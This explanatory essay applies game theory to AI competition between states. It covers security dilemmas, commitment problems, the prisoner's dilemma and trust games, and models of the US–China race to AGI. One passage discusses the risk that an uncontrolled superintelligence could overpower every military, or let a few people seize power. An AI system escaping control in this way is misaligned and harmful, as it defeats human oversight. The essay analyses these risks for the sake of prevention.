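# Can AI systems be designed so that cooperation is the dominant strategy? Commitment problems and security dilemmas in AI-mediated conflict

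## What are the security dilemma, the commitment problem and a dominant strategy?

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Two countries that want only to be left alone can arm against each other for decades this way. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some bargain to fighting, but the bargain fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority exists to enforce it. Political scientists study both problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other side does.

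Researchers have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence because AI may change the choices states face. States could let software make some decisions or monitor an agreement, and they may also fight over who builds the most capable systems. If cooperation were every state's dominant strategy, states could keep the peace without having to trust one another. Whether anyone could arrange this depends on the game the states are in.

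### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two states each choose whether to disarm (cooperate) or arm (defect) without seeing the other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the customary labels for these payoffs: T for temptation (3), R for reward (2), P for punishment (1) and S for sucker (0). Any numbers in the order T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. In the trust game, also called the stag hunt or the assurance game, the top two payoffs are swapped, so each state gets 3 if both cooperate, and a state that defects while the other cooperates gets only 2.

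| A state's own choice | Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma, other defects | Trust game, other cooperates | Trust game, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other side cooperates, a state gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other side defects, the state gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning always better than every alternative. Both states defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects, were 1 instead of 0, defecting would be only weakly dominant, meaning never worse than any alternative and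 sometimes better.

The argument doesn't depend on the other side's intentions. If the other state cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an average payoff of 2p, and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting yields 1 more for every value of p, so a state has no reason to cooperate even if it is certain that the other will.

In the trust game, a state's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to the other state cooperating. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. Neither choice is dominant, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and in general a state should cooperate when p exceeds (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two hunters can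 catch a stag together for a payoff of 4 each or catch hares alone for 3, so each should hunt stag only if more than 75% sure that the other will too.

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma also differ when one side moves first and the other can see it. A hunter who sees a partner go after the stag does best to follow, and the partner, knowing this, goes. Moving first doesn't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who could each use the other's help. Whoever got help first would have no reason to return it, so the neighbour, foreseeing this, doesn't help, and both lose their harvests.

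### Arming out of fear

Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. In Herz's account, it begins with anarchy, which in political science means that groups live side by side with no government above them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the rest less secure and drives them to prepare for the worst, even if nobody wants a war.

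*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the best-known analysis, contrasts states with private individuals. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade, whatever British ministers intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought it a much greater danger to Britain than the British navy was to Germany, because German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin.

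A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reproduces, shows how a participant in a security dilemma reasoned. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better or worse off than before. Nicholson favoured building the railway. He left out the fourth possibility, that neither country built, which was the only reason to seek an agreement.

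Jervis argued that fear of being exploited, the outcome with payoff S, drives the security dilemma most strongly. In the threshold formula, lowering S raises the confidence a state needs before it cooperates. If being caught disarmed would mean national ruin, S in the trust game might be −3 instead of 0. A state would then have to be more than 80% sure that its rival will cooperate before cooperating is the better choice, even though it values joint cooperation as much as before. States that can survive a betrayal can be more trusting. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, isolated by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to reveal its intentions. Austria, with strong powers on all sides, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' domestic politics before trouble spread.

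In this account, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether states can tell offensive arms and postures from defensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states content with what they have behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may find ways to be safe together |
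| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; an aggressor's choice of arms gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history belongs at the upper right. Fortifications favoured the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that went with them could also support an attack. In his nuclear example of the upper left, both sides rely on land-based missiles that carry several warheads each. One missile can destroy several of the enemy's on the ground, so whoever fires first gains. Missiles on submarines come close to the lower right. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are poorly suited to finding and sinking other submarines, so one side can build more without endangering the other side's submarines. If submarines became easy to hunt, this case would move to the lower left.

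Europe before 1914 fits two cells, depending on whether it is classified by its leaders' beliefs or by the actual technology. The leaders thought that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They raced to arm and mobilise, much as expected in the upper-left cell. Yet Jervis held that the technology favoured defence, and that the decade would have been doubly stable had they understood this. On this reading, mistaken beliefs about weapons can do as much damage as the weapons themselves. Jervis conceded that the theory has trouble explaining how the same powers avoided war in a series of earlier crises.

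Rosato (2026) disputes this scheme in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, technology that favours defenders would produce less cooperation than the table suggests. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree with the scheme that a strong advantage for defence is best. But in their model, where two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, welfare falls as attack becomes easier and then partly recovers, so making attack slightly harder would not necessarily make anyone better off.

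A state also needs to know what kind of rival it faces. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which the standard policy is to deter, from insecure ones, where the security dilemma complicates the choice. A heavily armed country may be either. Jervis had warned that a state that is only frightened will reduce its arms if others conciliate it, but will respond to confrontation with confrontation.

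### Why fight, when fighting is costly?

Fearon (1995) objected in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the usual accounts of the security dilemma do not explain how a wasteful arms race becomes a war, because they leave out bargaining. War destroys things of value, so two states that could foresee its likely result could agree to something close to that result beforehand and avoid the destruction. An explanation of war therefore has to show why states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

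Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of 60%, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30 is better for both than fighting, so A's share can be anywhere between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is scaled to 1, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of war. Its width is the sum of those costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A's expected gain of 50 from war doesn't explain why A would fight, because A should still prefer a settlement that gives it 60.

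The result rests on three assumptions: some true probability of victory exists, leaders do not like gambling for its own sake, and the stakes are divisible. Fearon argued that even when a stake cannot be divided, such as a throne claimed by two princes, states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. The United States, for example, paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. States could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts.

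That leaves two main reasons why a deal might fail, one of which is private information. Suppose A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, while B believes its own chance is 60%. A holds out for more than 70, B holds out for more than 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Talking may not solve this, because each side gets a better bargain by seeming stronger than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side may also have information that is too useful to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan understood much better than Russia how the two armies compared, and Russian leaders refused concessions because they felt sure of their own strength. Japan could hardly have corrected them, because they would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

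The commitment problem would remain even if both sides knew everything. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers, each of whom prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a credible commitment, a promise the other believes will hold, to leave the other alone. The two states in the example would face the same temptation if A won 75% of the time when it attacked first and 45% when B did. To keep A from attacking, a deal would have to leave it with more than 75 − 10 = 65. To keep B from attacking, the deal would have to give B more than 55 − 10 = 45, which would leave A with less than 55, so no deal could do both.

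A split of 60 to 40 would still be better for both sides than war, but both would break it. For A, attacking an unsuspecting rival is worth 65, peace 60, a war in which both attack at once 50, and being attacked 35. B's payoffs for the same outcomes are 45, 40, 30 and 15. Both sets of payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, so a large enough first-strike advantage has turned a bargaining problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

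Fearon doubted that this pure case has caused many wars. The leaders of July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they did not reason that war was unavoidable because someone would always want to attack. They had also already lived at peace with the same weapons. Fearon thought first-strike advantages were more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so aggravate other causes of war. He gave more weight to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

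Fearon was dismissive of the trust game, arguing that if two states both prefer peace as long as the other keeps it, they could surely just talk. Jervis had been less hopeful, because a player who voices suspicion makes the others more suspicious. Fearon seems right when both states know they are in a trust game. But a state with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma would also claim to want only mutual restraint, so its rival cannot tell from the claim alone which payoffs it has.

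### Where AI enters

States may compete over AI itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to this competition. The essay notes that satellites can help outsiders estimate the size of a data centre, but what runs inside is far harder to discover, which makes it an important kind of private information. The essay also estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises, though *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might make a promise of restraint believable in advance.

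AI may also serve as an adviser to decision-makers or as a delegate that decides for them. Advisory systems are already in use. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, thanks in part to AI, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Maven system has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes another advisory tool. Language models acted as delegates in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

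An adviser can change a leader's estimate of what the rival will do, but not the payoffs of the conflict. In a trust game, that estimate determines the leader's choice. An adviser can also change how fast events move. Jervis thought that states with time to react and room for error could safely ignore the first ambiguous sign of a threat. If one side decides faster, the other may have less of both.

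Finally, AI may help enforce or verify agreements. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, distinguishes enforcement from verification, the collection of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it may still be enough in the trust game. If inspections raise a state's confidence that its rival will cooperate from 40% to 90%, cooperating goes from having the lower expected payoff (1.2 against 1.4) to having the higher one (2.7 against 1.9). In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a state arms even with proof that its rival has disarmed, because arming yields 3 and disarming yields 2. For verification to support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the evidence has to trigger a consequence, such as a penalty or, if the parties meet repeatedly, an end to cooperation.

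Demand for such tools has grown. New START, the last treaty limiting the deployed strategic nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expected the loss of the treaty's limits and information exchanges to increase mistrust and push military planning towards worst cases. Its report *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes "cooperative technical means" for checking nuclear arms. But the access that proves a state's compliance may also expose its weaknesses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how AI and advanced satellites could affect this trade-off between transparency and security.

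The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict and advanced AI describes a more speculative tool, a war simulator that both sides trust. The two sides would let one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory instead of fighting. In the example above, A's 60% chance at the whole prize is worth 60 to it, compared with 50 from war, and B's 40% chance is worth 40, compared with 30 from war. But B has a 60% chance of losing the draw, and if it loses, it gets nothing by accepting the result, while it could still expect 30 on average from a real war. The simulator can settle a disagreement about strength, but the scheme works only if the loser can commit to accept the result, which the Foundation treats as a separate problem.

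### Dominant for whom, and in which game?

AI systems cannot be designed so that cooperation is the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma as it stands, because its payoffs make defecting dominant. Making cooperation dominant requires a different game, with the payoffs changed in two ways. R must exceed T, so that no state gains by exploiting a cooperator, and S must exceed P, so that a state does better to cooperate even when its rival defects. The trust game meets only the first condition. The second is much more demanding, since it requires a state to be better off disarming than staying armed when its rival stays armed.

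Whether cooperation is dominant also depends on whose payoffs one counts. An AI agent could be built to value the sum of both sides' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperation is strictly dominant for this agent because it adds 1 to the sum whatever the other side does. But the state that deployed the agent still gets 0 if its rival deploys one that defects. The choice between deploying a cooperating agent and a defecting one is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a state that cares only about its own payoff picks the defecting agent.

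For peace, the test has to apply to the states, or whoever else deploys the systems. The question is whether AI can change the game between them so that each does best to cooperate whatever the others do, including whatever software they send. A weaker aim is to make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium. No state would then gain by being the only one to defect, but each would still need a reason to believe that the others will cooperate.

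## Is competition over AI a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Governments that want to slow a race for advanced AI need to know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In a prisoner's dilemma the incentives have to change, while in a trust game each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Analysts disagree about which game describes the competition between the United States and China, mostly because they disagree about how dangerous racing is compared with losing.

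### RAND's two-country model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B, a smaller benefit from adopting the technology later.

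If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both also incur an added loss, c, which covers dangers such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons in the wrong hands or a war between great powers.

Against a rival at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Against a rival that accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so it gains the same amount at no further cost. Accelerating is therefore dominant when

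(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The better chance of being first is then worth 0.25 × (100 − 20) = 20, and which game it is depends on whether c is below or above 20.

| A country's own choice | c = 10, rival at baseline | c = 10, rival accelerates | c = 40, rival at baseline | c = 40, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 70 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

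With c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both stayed at baseline. With c at 40, they are in a trust game. A country does better at baseline if the probability that its rival also stays at baseline is above 20/c, which is 50%. If c were 100, the threshold would be only 20%. But no value of c makes staying at baseline dominant in this model, because a country that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger.

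Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. The game ends when AGI arrives, and the continuation probability δ is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each country stays at baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. If both follow it in the prisoner's dilemma with c at 10 and δ at 0.9, staying at baseline is worth 60, ignoring any profits earned along the way. Accelerating brings a 10% chance of getting 70 at once and a 90% chance of a mutual race worth 50, which averages 52. Restraint is now an equilibrium, and with these numbers it remains one as long as δ is above 0.5.

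Profits earned before AGI arrives can also help sustain cooperation. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, these profits are enough if both countries earn more per round at baseline than when both accelerate. Cooperation is weakest when leaders think AGI is close, because a country that cheats may then win before the other can respond. It also depends on each country noticing the other's acceleration.

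### The case for a trust game

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if these beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that leads.

One danger of competing to build superintelligence is war. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it could defeat that power's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power facing this threat might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional arms in the hope of keeping the war limited. It might steal the technology instead, and the rival would then lose its lead.

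Another risk is losing control of the AI, which would be most dangerous if the AI could overpower every military. Such a system would also probably come from very fast progress, since slower progress would let rivals keep up, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory in the race might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

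Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust game with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the other races. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint dominant and contradict their text.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

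The 10 is only illustrative, though, and another of their examples implies a much stricter test. In that example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Holding back is therefore twice as likely to lead to one of these outcomes, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. So even if the race is a trust game, we still know little about how much trust it requires.

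### Does the danger grow with the prize?

RAND's model sets c independently of A and B, so a big enough prize always produces a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for being first in the example above rises from 100 to 500, the better chance of winning is worth 0.25 × 480 = 120. If c stays at 40, this gain exceeds it and accelerating becomes dominant.

Katzke and Futerman deny that c would stay at 40, because whatever makes superintelligence worth winning also makes it dangerous. If c were always half of A − B, it would rise from 40 to 240, and the countries would still be in a trust game. When c is a fixed share of A − B, RAND's inequality no longer depends on the size of the prize, and accelerating is dominant only if that share is below 0.5 − x, which is 25% here. Abraham and colleagues list such a link between costs and rewards as a possible extension of their model.

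Restraint also has a different meaning in the two analyses. In RAND's model, one country still gets AGI when both hold back, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap* nobody builds superintelligence. A state that greatly fears coming second should therefore find mutual restraint more attractive in *The Manhattan Trap* than in RAND's model.

A model can also produce a race by leaving the danger out of the states' payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's security equals its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how strongly they compete. Under this formula, racing is dominant, but if ψ is below 1, two countries that advance equally both become more secure. Both therefore prefer a race to mutual restraint, a pattern game theorists call deadlock.

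*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how an accumulating risk of disaster can turn deadlock into a dilemma. In each round of its game, two unsafe developers get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each. Over the whole race, players who are always safe expect 59 each, while players who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Below that, the players have no reason to want an agreement.

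There is little evidence on how large c is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these surveys measured the total risk, and c is only the part that haste adds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think an attack more likely if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly, which supports the idea that the danger rises with the prize.

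Katzke and Futerman seem right about the extreme case they describe. Their argument is weaker for AI that would give a large but temporary lead, which might tempt a state to race without frightening its rivals into war.

### Can holding back pay when the rival races?

Cooperation is dominant only if a state also does better by holding back when its rival does not. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which it would. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure they base on expert surveys, and zero if a pausing state wins.

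For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that racing is dominant when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust game. Above 8.9, pausing is dominant. If one state has a clear lead, it may prefer to pause whatever its rival does, while the rival still races to overtake it.

The result above 8.9 depends on the assumption that a state can pause and still beat a racing rival. At even strength, the pausing state has an 18% chance of doing so, which is how its restraint prevents some catastrophes. A state that really stopped would have no such chance. If the 18% is set to zero, racing is always the better reply to a racing rival, as in RAND's model.

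Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a more convincing reason to slow down alone. They model two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, so the leader makes both firms safer by slowing down, until the other catches up.

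In one of their examples, the two firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the measure of risk is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by pausing briefly even against a rival that never slows. At 0.9, the leader is slightly better off racing against that rival, with a payoff of 0.3448 compared with 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival catches up. Only the leader can have this incentive to pause, because a firm that is behind doesn't reduce the risk by stopping.

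### Attack, defence and telling uses apart

Both of Jervis's variables are in dispute for AI: whether attack has the advantage, and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by inventing biological weapons or finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others worry about a missile defence so good that a state could strike first without fearing retaliation. Fearon has argued that countermeasures would defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to get around them. Rendall and colleagues consider the outcome very hard to predict. They warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis, a danger that also worried Jervis about Europe before 1914.

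Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology to argue that ordinary AI and superintelligence differ on the second variable, whether a state's choice of arms gives warning. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because armies and companies use much the same general-purpose systems, and those systems are spreading through whole economies. A superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the very largest data centres, and no other part of the economy would depend on it before it was finished. That would place it in the lower left of Jervis's table, where attack has the advantage but there is warning.

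This picture fits a separate government project better than the present industry. Technology companies already pursue AGI openly, largely by improving models they also sell. A data centre training the next commercial model might look just like one training a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Unless states can agree on a measurable line between permitted and forbidden development, superintelligence probably belongs in the upper left, the doubly dangerous case.

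### States, firms and leaders

All these models treat each competitor as a single actor with one set of payoffs, but the interests of a government's leaders may differ from their country's. Concentrated power, the third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, harms citizens and legislatures but could benefit whoever controls the system, so an ambitious leader may see it as a reason to race. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every four years may choose policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest.

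Firms' own incentives matter too, though RAND's model assumes that governments direct the firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the losses to society. Some company leaders describe a trust game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

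In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the call. These statements don't show whether the firms face a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust, because in either case a firm would want its rivals to slow down. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the established firms' profits.

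Even firms with trust-game payoffs may fail to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* considers two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

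Trust is harder when there are more players. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a many-player prisoner's dilemma if certain payoff conditions hold. In some such models, the temptation to defect grows with the number of players because each suffers only a small share of the harm it causes. Extinction is different because every player would suffer all of it. But if one reckless developer is enough to cause disaster, each has to trust all the others. If a firm is 90% sure that each of seven rivals will hold back, and the rivals act independently, it can be only 48% sure that all seven will.

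Leaders may also disagree about the payoffs. RAND's model assumes that both countries see the risks the same way, but there is little sign that they do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Judging by China's public words and conduct, they doubt that it is trying to win a race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they cite, considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American conduct has also been inconsistent, since Washington has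 repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

A difference in beliefs can start a race by itself. Suppose one leader thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, with the other payoffs as in the table. Accelerating is dominant for the first leader. The second would prefer that both hold back, but expects the first to accelerate and so accelerates too. Inspections would not help, because the second leader is right about what the first will do. To stop the race, someone would have to persuade the first leader that accelerating is more dangerous than they believe, or penalize it.

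## Why can a shift in power caused by AI make a peaceful bargain fail?

A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, which is why Fearon treated preventive war as a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition under which this problem leads to war. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, war can break out even when each state knows the other's strength and aims. Analysts disagree about whether AI would cause such a shift.

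### A promise that the stronger state will break

Suppose states A and B divide a prize worth 100 in every period, such as the income from a territory. Both value a payoff one period away at 90% of the same payoff now, so the stream is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 today. A war would decide who gets the prize from then on and cost each side 50. B has a 40% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 50 = 350 to B and 0.6 × 1,000 − 50 = 550 to A. If A took 60 and B took 40 in every period, peace would be worth 600 to A and 400 to B, so both would do better than by fighting.

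Now suppose that B's chance of winning will fall to 10% in the next period and stay there. War will then be worth only 50 to B, so B will settle for as little as 5 per period, and A will have no reason to give it 40 per period. The most A can offer B now is the whole of the current prize. Even with that offer, peace is worth 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145 to B, while war now is worth 350. B therefore fights, although both states know that a lasting 60–40 split would be better for them than war.

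If B's chance of winning will fall only to 35%, a war in the next period will still be worth 300 to B. Peace can then be worth up to 100 + 0.9 × 300 = 370 to B, so A can buy B off. A can't do this if B's chance will fall below about 33%.

These figures assume, as Fearon's model does, that A will later push B to its minimum. In that model, war follows if

δp₂ − p₁ > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the weight on the next period (0.9 here), p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war as a multiple of one period's prize (0.5 here). The right side is 0.005. The left side is 0.21 if B's chance falls to 10%, and −0.015 if it falls to 35%.

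Powell's condition allows A to be more generous. It assumes only that A will never accept less than it could get by fighting. If B's chance falls to 10%, fighting will be worth 850 to A, which leaves at most 150 for B.

| B's chance of winning from the next period | Value to B of war now | Best peace for B if A later pushes B to its minimum | Best peace for B if A later keeps only its own minimum |
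|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 350 | 370 | 460 |
| 30% | 350 | 325 | 415 |
| 10% | 350 | 145 | 235 |

In general, no credible offer can prevent war if

δW<sub>A</sub>(t + 1) − W<sub>A</sub>(t) > V − [W<sub>A</sub>(t) + W<sub>B</sub>(t)],

where W<sub>A</sub>(t) and W<sub>B</sub>(t) are what each state can secure by fighting at time t, and V is the value of the whole stream. The left side measures how much A's power grows, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If B's chance falls to 10%, the left side is 0.9 × 850 − 550 = 215 and the right side is 1,000 − 900 = 100. If it falls to 30%, the left side is only 35. Peace is then possible, but B has to be able to count on A to share some of the savings later.

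Whether a peaceful bargain fails depends on the speed of the shift in power as well as its size. Suppose B's chance of winning still falls from 40% to 10%, but by five percentage points per period. A can then keep the peace, even if B expects to get no more than its minimum, because each loss of power is small enough for A to compensate B for it in advance. A gives B 80 in the first period, then 75, 70, 65, 60 and 55, and B's share drops to 5 after that.

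Powell also showed that the threshold rises with the destructiveness of war. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both states care almost as much about the future as the present, B fights when A's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d / (1 − d). That is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the prize, and 25 points if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough to make B fight.

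The same threshold applies to first-strike advantages, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. It also applies to bargaining over sources of power, such as a mountain pass. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Advanced chips may be a modern example, since a state that gives them up strengthens its rival in the next negotiation.

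### What the weaker state fears

In Fearon's account, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think this problem alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

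The same goes for superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that other countries would welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the resulting wealth and leave them alone.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by limiting its new strength or sharing the sources of that strength. European powers used to expect a neighbour that gained territory to let them make gains too. The declining state, B, also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept a smaller share, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would have no need to fight now.

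### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

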